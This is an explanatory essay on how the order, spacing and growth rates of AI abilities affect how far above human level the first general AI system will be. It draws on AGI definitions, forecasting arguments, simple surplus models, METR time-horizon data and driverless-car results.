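# Does the order in which AI gains abilities decide how far above human level the first general system will be?

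## What "general" and "human level" mean in this question

A "general system" is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of cognitive work people do. AI has approached that range unevenly. Chess programs passed the human world champion in the 1990s, yet in 2025 leading chatbots still could not remember what happened last week and get better at a job because of it, as a new employee does in the first month.

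Forecasters disagree about what the first general system will look like. Some expect it to be about as good as a skilled person at most things, better at a few, and not hopeless at any. Others expect that by the time an AI gains the last missing skill, it will already be far better than people at nearly everything else, so there will never be an AI that is roughly human-level across the board.

The difference matters because the colleague picture includes a period, perhaps of years, when researchers can study roughly human-level systems and use them for work that includes making later systems safe. If the other picture is right, that period is very short or never happens.

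This question is about how far above human level the first general system will be. People often confuse it with the questions of when that system will arrive and how fast AI will progress afterwards, which is usually called "takeoff". A system that arrives in 2027 could have exactly the same strengths and weaknesses as one that arrives in 2045. The first general system could be superhuman at most things and then improve slowly for a decade, or it could start out barely at human level and be followed within months by something much stronger. An argument for an early date or a fast takeoff is therefore not, by itself, an argument for a high starting point.

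### Comparing a machine with people

"Human level" depends on which people a system is compared with. Most people know no French, so a program with fifty stock phrases writes it better than they do. For this reason, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks*, an online essay from October 2025, argues for using the average person. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on AI policy, sets the highest bar of the four. It reserves "full" AGI for systems that match or beat top experts at essentially all cognitive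 tasks, and admits that no human has that kind of intelligence.

A system's capability profile is its set of scores across many abilities, relative to the reference group. These scores can conveniently be expressed in standard deviations (SDs), the usual measure of spread in a group, with zero as the group's average. If scores follow a bell curve, a person one SD above average beats about 84 percent of the group, and a person two SDs above beats about 98 percent. The lowest score in the profile is the capability floor, and a system is "jagged" if its scores are very uneven by human standards.

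Take an invented system with just four abilities. It stands at +5 in arithmetic, +3 in reading, +1 in planning and −1 in learning on the job. Its floor is −1 and its average is +2. Now suppose engineers fix the learning and nothing else changes. At the moment the last score reaches zero, which is the last threshold, the system is at least at human level everywhere, and it stands 5, 3 and 1 SDs above that level in the other three abilities. Those heights are its surplus. (In practice the other abilities would probably go on improving while the engineers worked, and the surplus would grow.)

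A profile has to belong to one system, and it is not always obvious where one system ends. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an unreleased model produced the proposed proof, and the public model GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. Independent experts had not yet scrutinised it. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) warns against crediting one system with what several have done together. Tools also make it harder to decide what to count as part of a system. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to test the whole system, including built-in tools, but they concede that a system that looks up a historical event on the internet has demonstrated search rather than memory.

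### Four bars for "general"

The strictest common reading of "general" is at least human level at every ability. If x₁ to xₙ are the ability scores, with human level set at 0, the condition is min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ 0, so only the lowest score matters. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) contains a formal version of this rule. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, scores an agent in each family by its worst result there, and awards a level only to an agent that clears a threshold in every family.

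AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies forecasts about AI, argued on its page about human-level AI that a machine at least as good as a person at each skill will in practice be much better at many of them, and so may seem "very super-human" rather than "human-level".

Averaging the scores gives a different answer. The invented system above averages +2, so it met this standard well before anyone taught it to learn on the job. An average lets strength in one ability offset incapacity in another, so a system that was good enough at arithmetic could in principle meet the standard with no other abilities at all.

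The average bar also settles part of the question by definition. If progress comes in small steps, the first system to reach an average of zero has an average surplus of about zero, so the colleague picture holds however uneven the system's abilities are. The every-ability bar favors a larger surplus, because no score may be below zero and any unevenness left in the profile must be above it. Two forecasters could agree on every future measurement of every ability and still disagree about whether the first general system was superhuman, because they used different bars.

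AI Impacts also considered a looser standard, "competitive with a human", for a machine that has some superhuman talents and lacks some human skills. It objected that the standard is hard to define in a way that picks out anything interesting. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and in that sense a microscope might count as superhuman. A machine as valuable as a person need not have agency or unusual cognitive ability, or tend to displace workers. AI Impacts kept the stricter meaning but cautioned that much of what people predict about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies. A system that lacks one human skill can still transform an industry that doesn't need that skill.

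The fourth bar concerns paid work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd took this to mean that one would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job, and judged that AI had clearly not reached that level. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the term in its briefing *AGI* for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that take months.

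The work bar may be stricter than the word "most" suggests, because each job requires many abilities, and a system that lacks just one ability can fail at a great many jobs. Almost all jobs, for example, require some learning. For abilities that most jobs share, the work bar may therefore come close to the every-ability bar, but it excludes abilities nobody pays for.

Definitions of human level also differ in how they treat cost. AI Impacts distinguishes a machine that can reproduce a person's work at any price, say ten billion dollars a year, from one that is as cheap as the person. The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022 define "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Any technology that meets this definition is above human workers at everything from the first day, regardless of the order in which it gained its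 abilities.

The choice of definition might hardly have mattered if AI had advanced smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee to that of a human. The policy researcher Helen Toner points out that AI could then have met all the usual definitions at roughly the same time, but that with jagged progress it is likely to meet them at very different times.

People who make public claims about AGI rarely say what standard they are using. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally "I do think we're there". AGI Society observed that neither gave a definition or a test. The same month, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser traced how the term had shifted from meaning breadth to meaning something close to superhuman intelligence.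 Musser treats breadth and level as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". That seems right about machines, and it is one reason not to assume that progress will stay near that level for long. But for anyone who uses "AGI" to mean superintelligence, the first AGI will be far above human level by definition.

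### How researchers have drawn the bar

Morris and colleagues classify each AI system by both breadth (narrow or general) and performance (one of five levels). The examples below are their classifications, most from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early language program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
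| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The narrow column had entries at every level when the general column had entries only in its first row. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, and it may perform better on the rest. So a "Competent AGI" could be superhuman at many tasks without its label showing it.

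Morris and colleagues don't specify what percentage of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably not 100, since individual people have gaps too. If the abilities that AI acquires last are among those the definition doesn't require, the first general system arrives sooner and exceeds human level by less. The same applies to physical skills, which Morris and colleagues leave out of the requirement and note seem to lag behind the rest. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, proposed a set of tests that includes working as a cook in an arbitrary kitchen. If that test were required, the first general system might not arrive until robotics had advanced enough, and AI would have more time to improve at reading and mathematics before then.

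Morris and colleagues require "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They also say that the order in which skills arrive may matter for safety, for example if an AI becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

One complaint about the scheme is that it has only two levels of breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead propose degrees of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, these degrees rise with the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. On a graded scale, each degree has its own first system, so no single system counts as the first general one.

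Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Morris's co-authors, has since defined two levels of AGI, which The Decoder reported from an interview in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, up to new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. To establish minimal AGI, Legg would have a system pass a suite of typical human tasks and then let teams of people search for weak points for months, with full access to its workings. His standard therefore applies to every ability, and the search is a serious attempt to enforce it. Legg's definitions do not establish that those three to six years will be the period of human-level systems that the colleague picture promises.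 They specify only the level of the weakest abilities at the start and end of the period, and the strongest could be anywhere above that.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult, using tests borrowed from psychology. Its ten domains follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on about a century of test results. Three of the domains concern memory: holding information in mind for a moment (working memory), storing it for the long term, and retrieving it later. Three more are vision, hearing and speed, and the other four are mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, general knowledge, and literacy. Each domain contributes up to 10 percent of the score, and a total of 100 percent means AGI.

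The cap on each domain has two effects. First, a system cannot earn an eleventh point for superhuman mathematics, so it must reach the cap in every domain to score 100 percent. Below 100 percent, the total behaves like an average. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent with zero for long-term memory storage and suffer from a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Second, the cap hides any ability above it. A system that barely reaches the cap in all ten domains gets the same 100 percent as one that also far exceeds everybody in nine of them. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, as AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. Under their definitions, the first system to score 100 percent could already be most of the way to superintelligence.

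Burnell and colleagues propose scoring ten faculties separately, without combining the scores into a total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Evaluators would give people and the machine the same tasks under the same conditions, then report the percentage of the people that the machine beats on each faculty.

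Three hypothetical profiles illustrate the result. The first system falls below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle in at least some real situations. The second beats the median on all ten. The third reaches the 99th percentile on all ten and can match almost anyone in the sample at anything. The researchers say experiments are still needed to find out how much a given weakness would hurt in actual work.

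Beating the median on all ten faculties is a demanding standard. Half of all people beat the median on any one faculty, but if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat it on all ten. Human abilities are correlated to some extent, so the true share is larger, but it is still well short of half. For the 99th percentile, the same calculation gives one person in a hundred billion billion, which is effectively nobody. A machine that only just meets a standard covering every ability is therefore already unusual by human standards, even before counting how far it exceeds that standard on some abilities.

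### Two dissents

Some researchers think the first general system is already here. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models have human-level general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they define general intelligence as breadth across many domains with real depth in them. It does not require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either, nor does it require a humanlike mind or superhuman ability. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, the second includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people manage. They judged that the best models of early 2026 had met the first two.

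Much of this is persuasive as a complaint about double standards. People misremember and have large gaps in their knowledge, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. But an adult who knows no chemistry can usually learn some, whereas a system that cannot retain what it learns has no way to close its other gaps. *Turing cycles* (2026), a critical reply, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". If they are right all the same, the first general system was superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, and neither picture of its arrival was quite correct. The question about a system with every ability remains open, because their standard does not require every ability.

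In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject generality as a goal, as *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* did in 2025. They argue that humans are not general at all, because evolution fitted people to a narrow set of tasks and people fail to notice the tasks outside it. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers play far better. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible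 problems.

They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI, meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They expect specialists to beat generalists because limited resources go further on fewer tasks. Where a job needs several specialists, they would have engineers combine them.

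Goldfeder and colleagues do not discuss how this goal could affect the surplus. If developers follow their advice, the first AI able to do the full range of human work may be an assembly of specialists, most of them built to be superhuman from the start.

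## How a late skill would leave the first general system superhuman elsewhere

A self-driving car needs many skills. It has to keep to its lane, read signs, judge how fast other cars are going, notice cyclists and guess whether a child at the roadside is about to run out. Engineers are unlikely to bring all of these up to the standard of a human driver in the same year. By the time the last skill reaches that standard, and the car is safe enough to drive anywhere, it may be much better than people at noticing cyclists.

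*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts' review of reasons to expect sudden progress, uses the example to illustrate an argument about "uneven skills". To replace a person at a task, a machine needs at least a minimum level in every skill the task requires. By the time it reaches the minimum in the last skill, it should be well above people in some of the others. Likewise, the first AI that can do a wide variety of tasks as well as a person would do some parts of them much better.

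AI Impacts was asking whether this would cause a discontinuity, an advance that puts some measure of progress well above its past trend. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Chess programs, for example, jumped ahead by a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in the history of technology, and AI Impacts had verified only about five. The prediction in question was that cycling would suddenly become much safer when self-driving cars became common.

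AI Impacts doubts this argument for two reasons. First, the argument is hardly specific to AI. Any new machine or method is likely to have a different mix of strengths from the one it replaces, and such replacements happen all the time. If large jumps are rare, uneven skills can't be causing many of them. Second, people seldom have to hand over a whole task at once. Drivers already let computers find the route, so driverless cars will bring no leap in navigation. AI Impacts concedes that people can't use every strength of a machine this way. A human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer that can't drive safely.

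The verdict was that the argument "seems successfully countered", with two possible exceptions. Researchers might have overlooked a whole class of such jumps, for instance because the jumps happened in things that are hard to measure. There might also be some further reason to expect the effect with AGI specifically, especially if tools that help people do the same work did little to soften it.

### Height without a jump

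Both counterarguments concern sudden jumps, but a system can arrive far above human level without one. For example, a cyclist detector might get slightly better every month for fifteen years, overtaking human drivers in year five and going into the first driverless car in year fifteen. If carmakers had sold it as a warning system all along, cyclists would have become safer gradually. The driverless car would still be far better than people at noticing cyclists from its first day.

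Part of the point about replacements in general is that newcomers tend to start with big advantages in some areas, which lends some support to the claim about height. So AI Impacts does not contradict itself by doubting the jump on one page and expecting the first human-level machine to be superhuman on its page about human-level AI.

Driverless cars now provide some data on the bicycle example. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's self-driving company, compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over more than 220 million driverless miles. Its cars had 84 percent fewer injury crashes involving cyclists and 93 percent fewer involving pedestrians. A car can avoid cyclists by driving cautiously as well as by noticing them sooner, so crash counts don't directly measure how soon the cars detect cyclists. The cars also travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026),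 which falls short of being able to drive anywhere.

The same cars have trouble with school buses. American drivers must stop when a bus flashes its red lights, but Waymo's cars sometimes slow down or stop and then drive past. The company updated its software in late 2025. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the known incidents happened after the update, and in November 2026 the federal regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

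So the cars went into service while at least one skill still lagged, and they gained a large advantage over human drivers before every skill had reached human level. That advantage also came gradually. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week, a tiny share of American driving, and the company has added cities one at a time. Its cars also show that buyers and regulators don't always require a system to match humans at every ability.

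### A model of the last threshold

Some simple arithmetic makes the argument easier to examine. Suppose that ability *i* improves by rᵢ SDs a year and reaches human level at date tᵢ, its crossing time. At any other date *s* its level is rᵢ(s − tᵢ), which is negative before the crossing and positive after it. A system that needs every ability becomes general at the last threshold:

T = max(t₁, …, tₙ)

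The surplus of ability *i* at that moment is:

surplusᵢ = rᵢ(T − tᵢ)

An ability's surplus is its growth rate multiplied by the number of years between when it reached human level and when the last ability did. Growth before human level doesn't count, so an ability that took fifty years to reach that level has the same surplus as one that took five, if both reached it on the same day and have grown equally fast since.

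Here is an invented system with five abilities, each growing 0.5 SD a year. The dates are for illustration only.

| Ability | Crossing time | Level in late 2025 | Level in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2022 | +1.9 | +4.5 |
| Mathematics | 2024 | +0.9 | +3.5 |
| Programming | 2025 | +0.4 | +3.0 |
| Planning | 2027 | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| Learning on the job | 2031 | −2.6 | 0 |
| Average | late 2025 | 0 | +2.6 |

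In 2031 the system finally learns on the job as well as an average person. By then it writes at a level that about one person in 300,000 reaches, and its mean surplus is 2.6 SD. It was never roughly human-level at everything. Before 2031 it was what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls a "savant", superhuman at some things and far below people at others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* recounts how Schneider uses the idea to criticise the common assumption that AI will go from narrow to human-level to superintelligent in a straight line.

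If "general" means human level on average, the same system qualifies in late 2025, more than five years earlier. Its ability to learn on the job is then 2.6 SD below human level, and only about one person in 200 is that weak at a given ability. The mean surplus under the every-ability bar is also 2.6 SD, because with equal growth rates both quantities equal r(T − t̄), where t̄ is the average crossing time.

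Windows on Theory's *The shape of AGI* forecasts that AI will stay "incomparable to humans" for an extended period even after AGI. The years between 2025 and 2031 in the example fit that forecast if AGI is dated from 2025. If it is dated from 2031, the incomparable period has ended by the time AGI arrives, because no ability is still below human level.

Some researchers want a bar between the two. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score that penalises unevenness. The paper criticises the scoring method of Hendrycks and colleagues, which gave GPT-5 57 percent in 2025 even though current models scored close to zero for long-term memory storage. In the five-ability example, such a penalty would put the first general system between late 2025 and 2031, with a mean surplus between zero and 2.6 SD. A harsher penalty gives a later date and a larger surplus.

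### What goes on the list

In this example, changing the list of required abilities changes the surplus a good deal, even though the machine and its rate of progress stay the same. If learning on the job is removed from the list, the last threshold is crossed in 2027 and the mean surplus is 1.25 SD, less than half the original figure. If cooking in a strange kitchen is added as a sixth ability and reaches its threshold in 2040, the mean surplus is 5.9 SD and writing is 9 SD above the human average.

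The mean surplus also depends on how the abilities are divided. If the list has separate entries for letters, reports and stories, and all three crossed their thresholds in 2022, the mean surplus in 2031 rises from 2.6 to 3.1 SD, though the machine can do nothing new. A mean surplus is therefore hard to interpret without the list. The last threshold is less sensitive to such splitting and moves only if one of the new entries lags behind the rest.

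A higher performance requirement would also put the first general system further above human level. Burnell and colleagues mention a stricter test than beating the median person, in which the system must match the best score in the sample on every faculty. In a sample of 200 people, the best score on any one faculty would be about 2.7 SD above average. Improving at 0.5 SD a year, the five-ability system would need another five and a half years to pass, and would then average more than 5 SD above the median person.

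Nobody knows the real crossing times, so it is worth asking what to expect if they are partly a matter of chance. Suppose each date is an independent draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years, and every ability grows 0.5 SD a year. The expected mean surplus is then:

r × σ × mₙ

Here r is the growth rate, σ is the spread of the dates in years, and mₙ is the average of the largest of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. There is no simple formula for mₙ, but Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists it as 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The last of 10 abilities should cross about 4.6 years after the average one, and the last of 100 about 7.5 years after. Multiplying these delays by 0.5 gives the surpluses.

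| Number of abilities | Last crossing, years after the average | Mean surplus, independent dates | Mean surplus, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.7 SD | 0.9 SD |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.3 SD | 1.2 SD |
| 50 | 6.7 | 3.4 SD | 1.7 SD |
| 100 | 7.5 | 3.8 SD | 1.9 SD |
| 200 | 8.2 | 4.1 SD | 2.1 SD |

The first ability to reach human level has the longest time to grow before the last one gets there. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives the average distance between the smallest and largest draw as 3.08 standard deviations for 10 draws and 5.02 for 100. If the times at which abilities reach human level have a standard deviation of 3 years, the first gets there about 9 years before the last with 10 abilities and about 15 years before with 100. Its expected surplus is 4.6 SD with 10 abilities and 7.5 SD with 100.

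Adding abilities to the list matters less as the list grows. Going from 10 abilities to 100 adds about 1.5 SD to the mean surplus, and going from 100 to 200 adds less than 0.4. The spread of the dates has a much more direct effect, because doubling it always doubles the surplus. The estimate therefore depends much more on whether the crossing times typically differ by three years or by ten than on whether human intelligence has 100 components or 200.

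A bell curve also makes very late abilities rare. The dates in the five-ability example have a similar spread of about 3 years, but the mean surplus is 2.6 SD, compared with 1.7 SD for five abilities in the table, because of the long wait for learning on the job. If some real ability needs its own breakthrough, the table's figures are probably too low.

The surpluses in the table are too high if the crossing times are correlated. Suppose each crossing time is the sum of a shared part, such as a chip shortage that delays everything, and a part specific to that ability. If the shared part accounts for three quarters of the variance, any two crossing times have a correlation of 0.75. The shared delay shifts T and every tᵢ equally, so it cancels in the difference between them. The remaining quarter of the variance corresponds to half the standard deviation, so the effective spread falls from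 3 years to 1.5 and every surplus in the table halves. For 10 abilities, this lowers the surplus from a level that about one person in 90 reaches to one that about one in eight reaches.

If the dates when abilities reach human level have a correlation of ρ, the surplus is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The reduction is small until the correlation is strong, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces the surplus by only 29 percent. This assumes the total spread stays at 3 years. If a shared delay is added to differences that already have a 3-year spread, the whole schedule becomes less certain but the surplus doesn't shrink. Researchers usually measure correlations between test scores, which are a different quantity, because the scores for two abilities can be perfectly correlated even when the abilities reach human level ten years apart.

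### Why spacing matters more than order

Suppose the invented system had become able to learn on the job in 2022 and to write only in 2031, with the other dates unchanged. In 2031 it would have a surplus of 4.5 SD in learning on the job and none in writing, but its mean surplus would still be 2.6 SD. The mean is the same for all 120 possible orders of the five abilities. With equal growth rates, it is r(T − t̄), where r is the growth rate, T is the latest date and t̄ is the average date, and reordering the abilities changes neither T nor t̄.

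Spacing, in contrast, changes the mean surplus directly. If the first four abilities had all crossed in 2030, one year before the last, the mean surplus would be 0.4 SD and the system would look much like a human colleague. If only the last date changes, from 2031 to 2036, the mean surplus is 4.6 SD. A forecaster who knows that learning on the job comes last, or that mathematics comes before planning, can therefore infer nothing about the mean surplus without some idea of how long the gaps are. The order does decide which abilities have the largest surplus. This matters because living with an AI that is 4.5 SD above people at persuasion and average at judgement would be different from living with one that has the reverse profile.

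The overall speed of progress doesn't change the surpluses either. If research on every ability went twice as fast, the times at which abilities reach human level would be half as far apart, but each ability would grow twice as much per year, so the surpluses would be the same. Faster progress would still weaken the colleague picture, because any period of roughly human-level systems would be half as long.

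Order does matter if some abilities grow faster than others. Let one ability grow 1.5 SD a year and the other four 0.5. If the fast one crosses first, in 2022, it is 13.5 SD above human level by 2031 and the mean surplus is 4.4 SD. If the fast one crosses last, its speed has had no time to count, and the mean is 2.6 SD. In general:

mean surplus = r̄(T − t̄) − cov(r, t)

Here r̄ is the average growth rate and cov(r, t) is the covariance between growth rates and crossing times. If faster-growing abilities tend to cross human level earlier, the covariance is negative and the surplus is larger. This seems the more likely case, because among abilities that start equally far below human level, the fastest-growing will cross first. The model with equal rates may therefore underestimate the surplus.

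If all abilities grew equally, an AI's capability profile would rise without changing shape. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives weak support for equal growth. It describes the estimated profiles of several AI systems as "broadly consistent in shape", though they differ in overall level. Memory for facts, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, and the planning and simulation of actions, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. But the paper compares different systems rather than following one line of systems over many years, and its scale is not in human standard deviations. The gap between two abilities can also widen while their ranking stays the same.

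Order can also matter because some abilities help with others. For example, a system that could learn on the job from 2022 might use that ability to improve its writing, which would then reach human level in 2028 instead of 2031. The mean surplus would fall from 2.6 to 1.4 SD. Skill at AI research could have an even broader effect if it came early, because it might speed up work on all the remaining abilities, possibly by different amounts.

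The system's intended use also matters. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey sorts tasks by whether the best or the worst performance counts. One correct proof settles a mathematical problem, however many attempts failed before it, so an AI whose worst attempts are poor can still be very useful in mathematics. For a chatbot that talks to millions of people, the worst performance counts because a single conversation can do terrible harm. Both count in driving, where safety depends on superhuman senses and on never making mistakes that no person would make.

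A late skill delays generality only if the system has no other way to do the work, and machines don't always need the skills that people use for a task. The chess programs that first beat the world's best players probably had a poorer feel for a position than their opponents, and won by searching through vastly more moves. In 2023 an amateur beat one of the strongest Go programs by slowly encircling its stones, which showed that a program can be superhuman at Go without noticing a plan that a decent human player would have spotted. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" when a system uses its strengths to hide a deep weakness, and warn that they make it look more general than it is. The warning is fair if the strength makes up for the missing skill only some of the time. If the substitute is reliable, the system doesn't have to wait for the missing skill and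 reaches the last threshold earlier.

### Tasks in order of length

Another version of the argument is based on how long tasks take a person. Recognising an object takes a second, an exam takes an hour or so, and writing a large program or becoming proficient in a new field may take a month. Some forecasters expect that the first systems to match experts on 100-hour tasks will be far better than anyone at one-hour tasks.

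By the time a system can manage long projects, it has to be extremely reliable at short ones, because errors build up over many steps. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 steps. At 99.9 percent per step, its chance is 90 percent.

METR measures something close to this. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has an even chance of completing. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the horizon for software and research tasks doubles every seven months, and perhaps every four months in 2024. Going from one hour to 100 hours takes 6.6 doublings, which is 3.9 years at the slower pace and 2.2 at the faster. In the model above, with growth of 0.5 SD a year, the system would then be 1.9 or 1.1 SD above human level on hour-long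 tasks, better than 97 or 86 percent of the reference group. For the system to be far better than anyone, its ability on short tasks would have to grow much faster than 0.5 SD a year.

The evidence on reliability is more favorable. Ho (2025) observes in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that in METR's data, requiring an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent, which multiplies the odds of success by four, cuts the length of task a system can do to about a quarter. If this relation held over a wider range, a system with even odds on 100-hour tasks would have odds of 100 to 1 on one-hour tasks, a success rate of 99 percent. The professionals METR paid to try the tasks completed about half of the hour-long ones, although some gave up out of boredom or because quick guesses paid better. Success rates can't exceed 100 percent, so any further advantage has to be in speed or quality. According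 to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

The weakness of this version is that a task's length is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The differences between fields are even larger. In 2025, the horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

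Ho asked in May 2025 why models that could do hour-long software tasks had not automated most ten-minute tasks. On one set of simple computer tasks that took people a little under two minutes, people succeeded 73 percent of the time and the best AI slightly over 40 percent. Yet AI could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Ho also cites Tamay Besiroglu, who applied the same kind of analysis to chess and calculated time horizons of hours or days for the programs of the early 1990s, even though those programs could not do an hour of office work.

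Much of the remaining gap, in Ho's view, comes from reliability and context. Models that could do hour-long tasks with 50 percent success could do only 15-minute tasks at 80 percent and, by a rough extrapolation, tasks of less than a minute at 99 percent. An employer who needs 99 percent will therefore judge that AI has reached human level later than one who accepts 50 percent, and by then the AI's other abilities will be further ahead. Context is also missing. A model could already write an email faster than any person, but it had no record of last week's conversation or of what its user wanted. What it lacked may be less a skill than access to information.

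So if a system can do long tasks, we can infer that it can also do short tasks of the same kind. We can't infer that a system able to complete month-long software projects can do every job that takes two minutes.

### Ceilings and uneven growth

The model assumes that each ability keeps growing in a straight line until the last one reaches human level. Some abilities have a ceiling, though. A system can't make fewer than zero errors when adding two numbers or transcribing a clear recording. If every ability in the example stopped at 2 SD above human level, the mean surplus in 2031 would be 1.6 SD instead of 2.6. Ceilings can also make order matter. If only one ability stopped, at 1 SD, the mean would be 1.9 SD when that ability came first and 2.6 when it came last.

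Human level is not usually a ceiling. Chess programs were still improving decades after they passed the world champion. By 2024 the best had a rating of 3643 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) equates this to an expected win rate of 98.8 percent against the strongest human player of all time. The paper found no principled argument that AI would stop improving once it matched the most capable people. A ceiling can also depend on the measure. A program that wins 98.8 percent of its games against the best human has almost no room to improve by that standard, but its Elo rating can keep rising through games against other programs.

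Growth may also slow well before any ceiling, for example because developers lose interest in an ability once it is good enough to sell. If each ability grew half as fast after reaching human level, the mean surplus in the example would be 1.3 SD instead of 2.6. The surplus would be larger than 2.6 SD if developers instead put their money and attention into whatever the AI already did best.

Imprecise measurement adds a small error in the other direction. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system can give wildly different results when it repeats the same task. The every-ability bar depends on the lowest score, and the lowest of several noisy scores is often low through bad luck. If a system is exactly at human level on all ten of their faculties and each measurement is typically off by 0.3 SD, its lowest score will average 0.46 SD below human level. If the system improves by 0.5 SD a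 year, evaluators will recognise it as general almost a year late, and by then each of its abilities will have risen by nearly half an SD.

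## How long AI takes to pass through the range of human performance

The examples so far assumed, for convenience, that abilities grow by 0.5 SD a year. The history of AI can give a better estimate, because it shows how long machines took to pass through the human range on a task, from first matching a beginner to matching the best people alive.

Suppose the human range on some task is 6 SD wide, from 3 SD below the average to 3 SD above it. About one person in 740 reaches the top of that range. If AI crosses the range in six months, it improves by 12 SD a year, so an ability that reaches the human average three months before the general system arrives will match the best people by then. If the crossing takes 48 years, AI improves by an eighth of an SD a year. An ability that reaches the average three years before the general system arrives will then be less than 0.4 SD above average, better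 than about 65 percent of people. The earlier figure of 0.5 SD a year corresponds to a crossing of 12 years.

An ability's surplus is its growth rate multiplied by its head start, so an ability reaches the top of this range if its head start is at least half as long as its crossing time. This holds whether the crossing takes months or decades, so a slow crossing doesn't by itself make the colleague picture correct. Chess programs took about half a century to cross the human range, but they are now far above it because other abilities have taken even longer to arrive.

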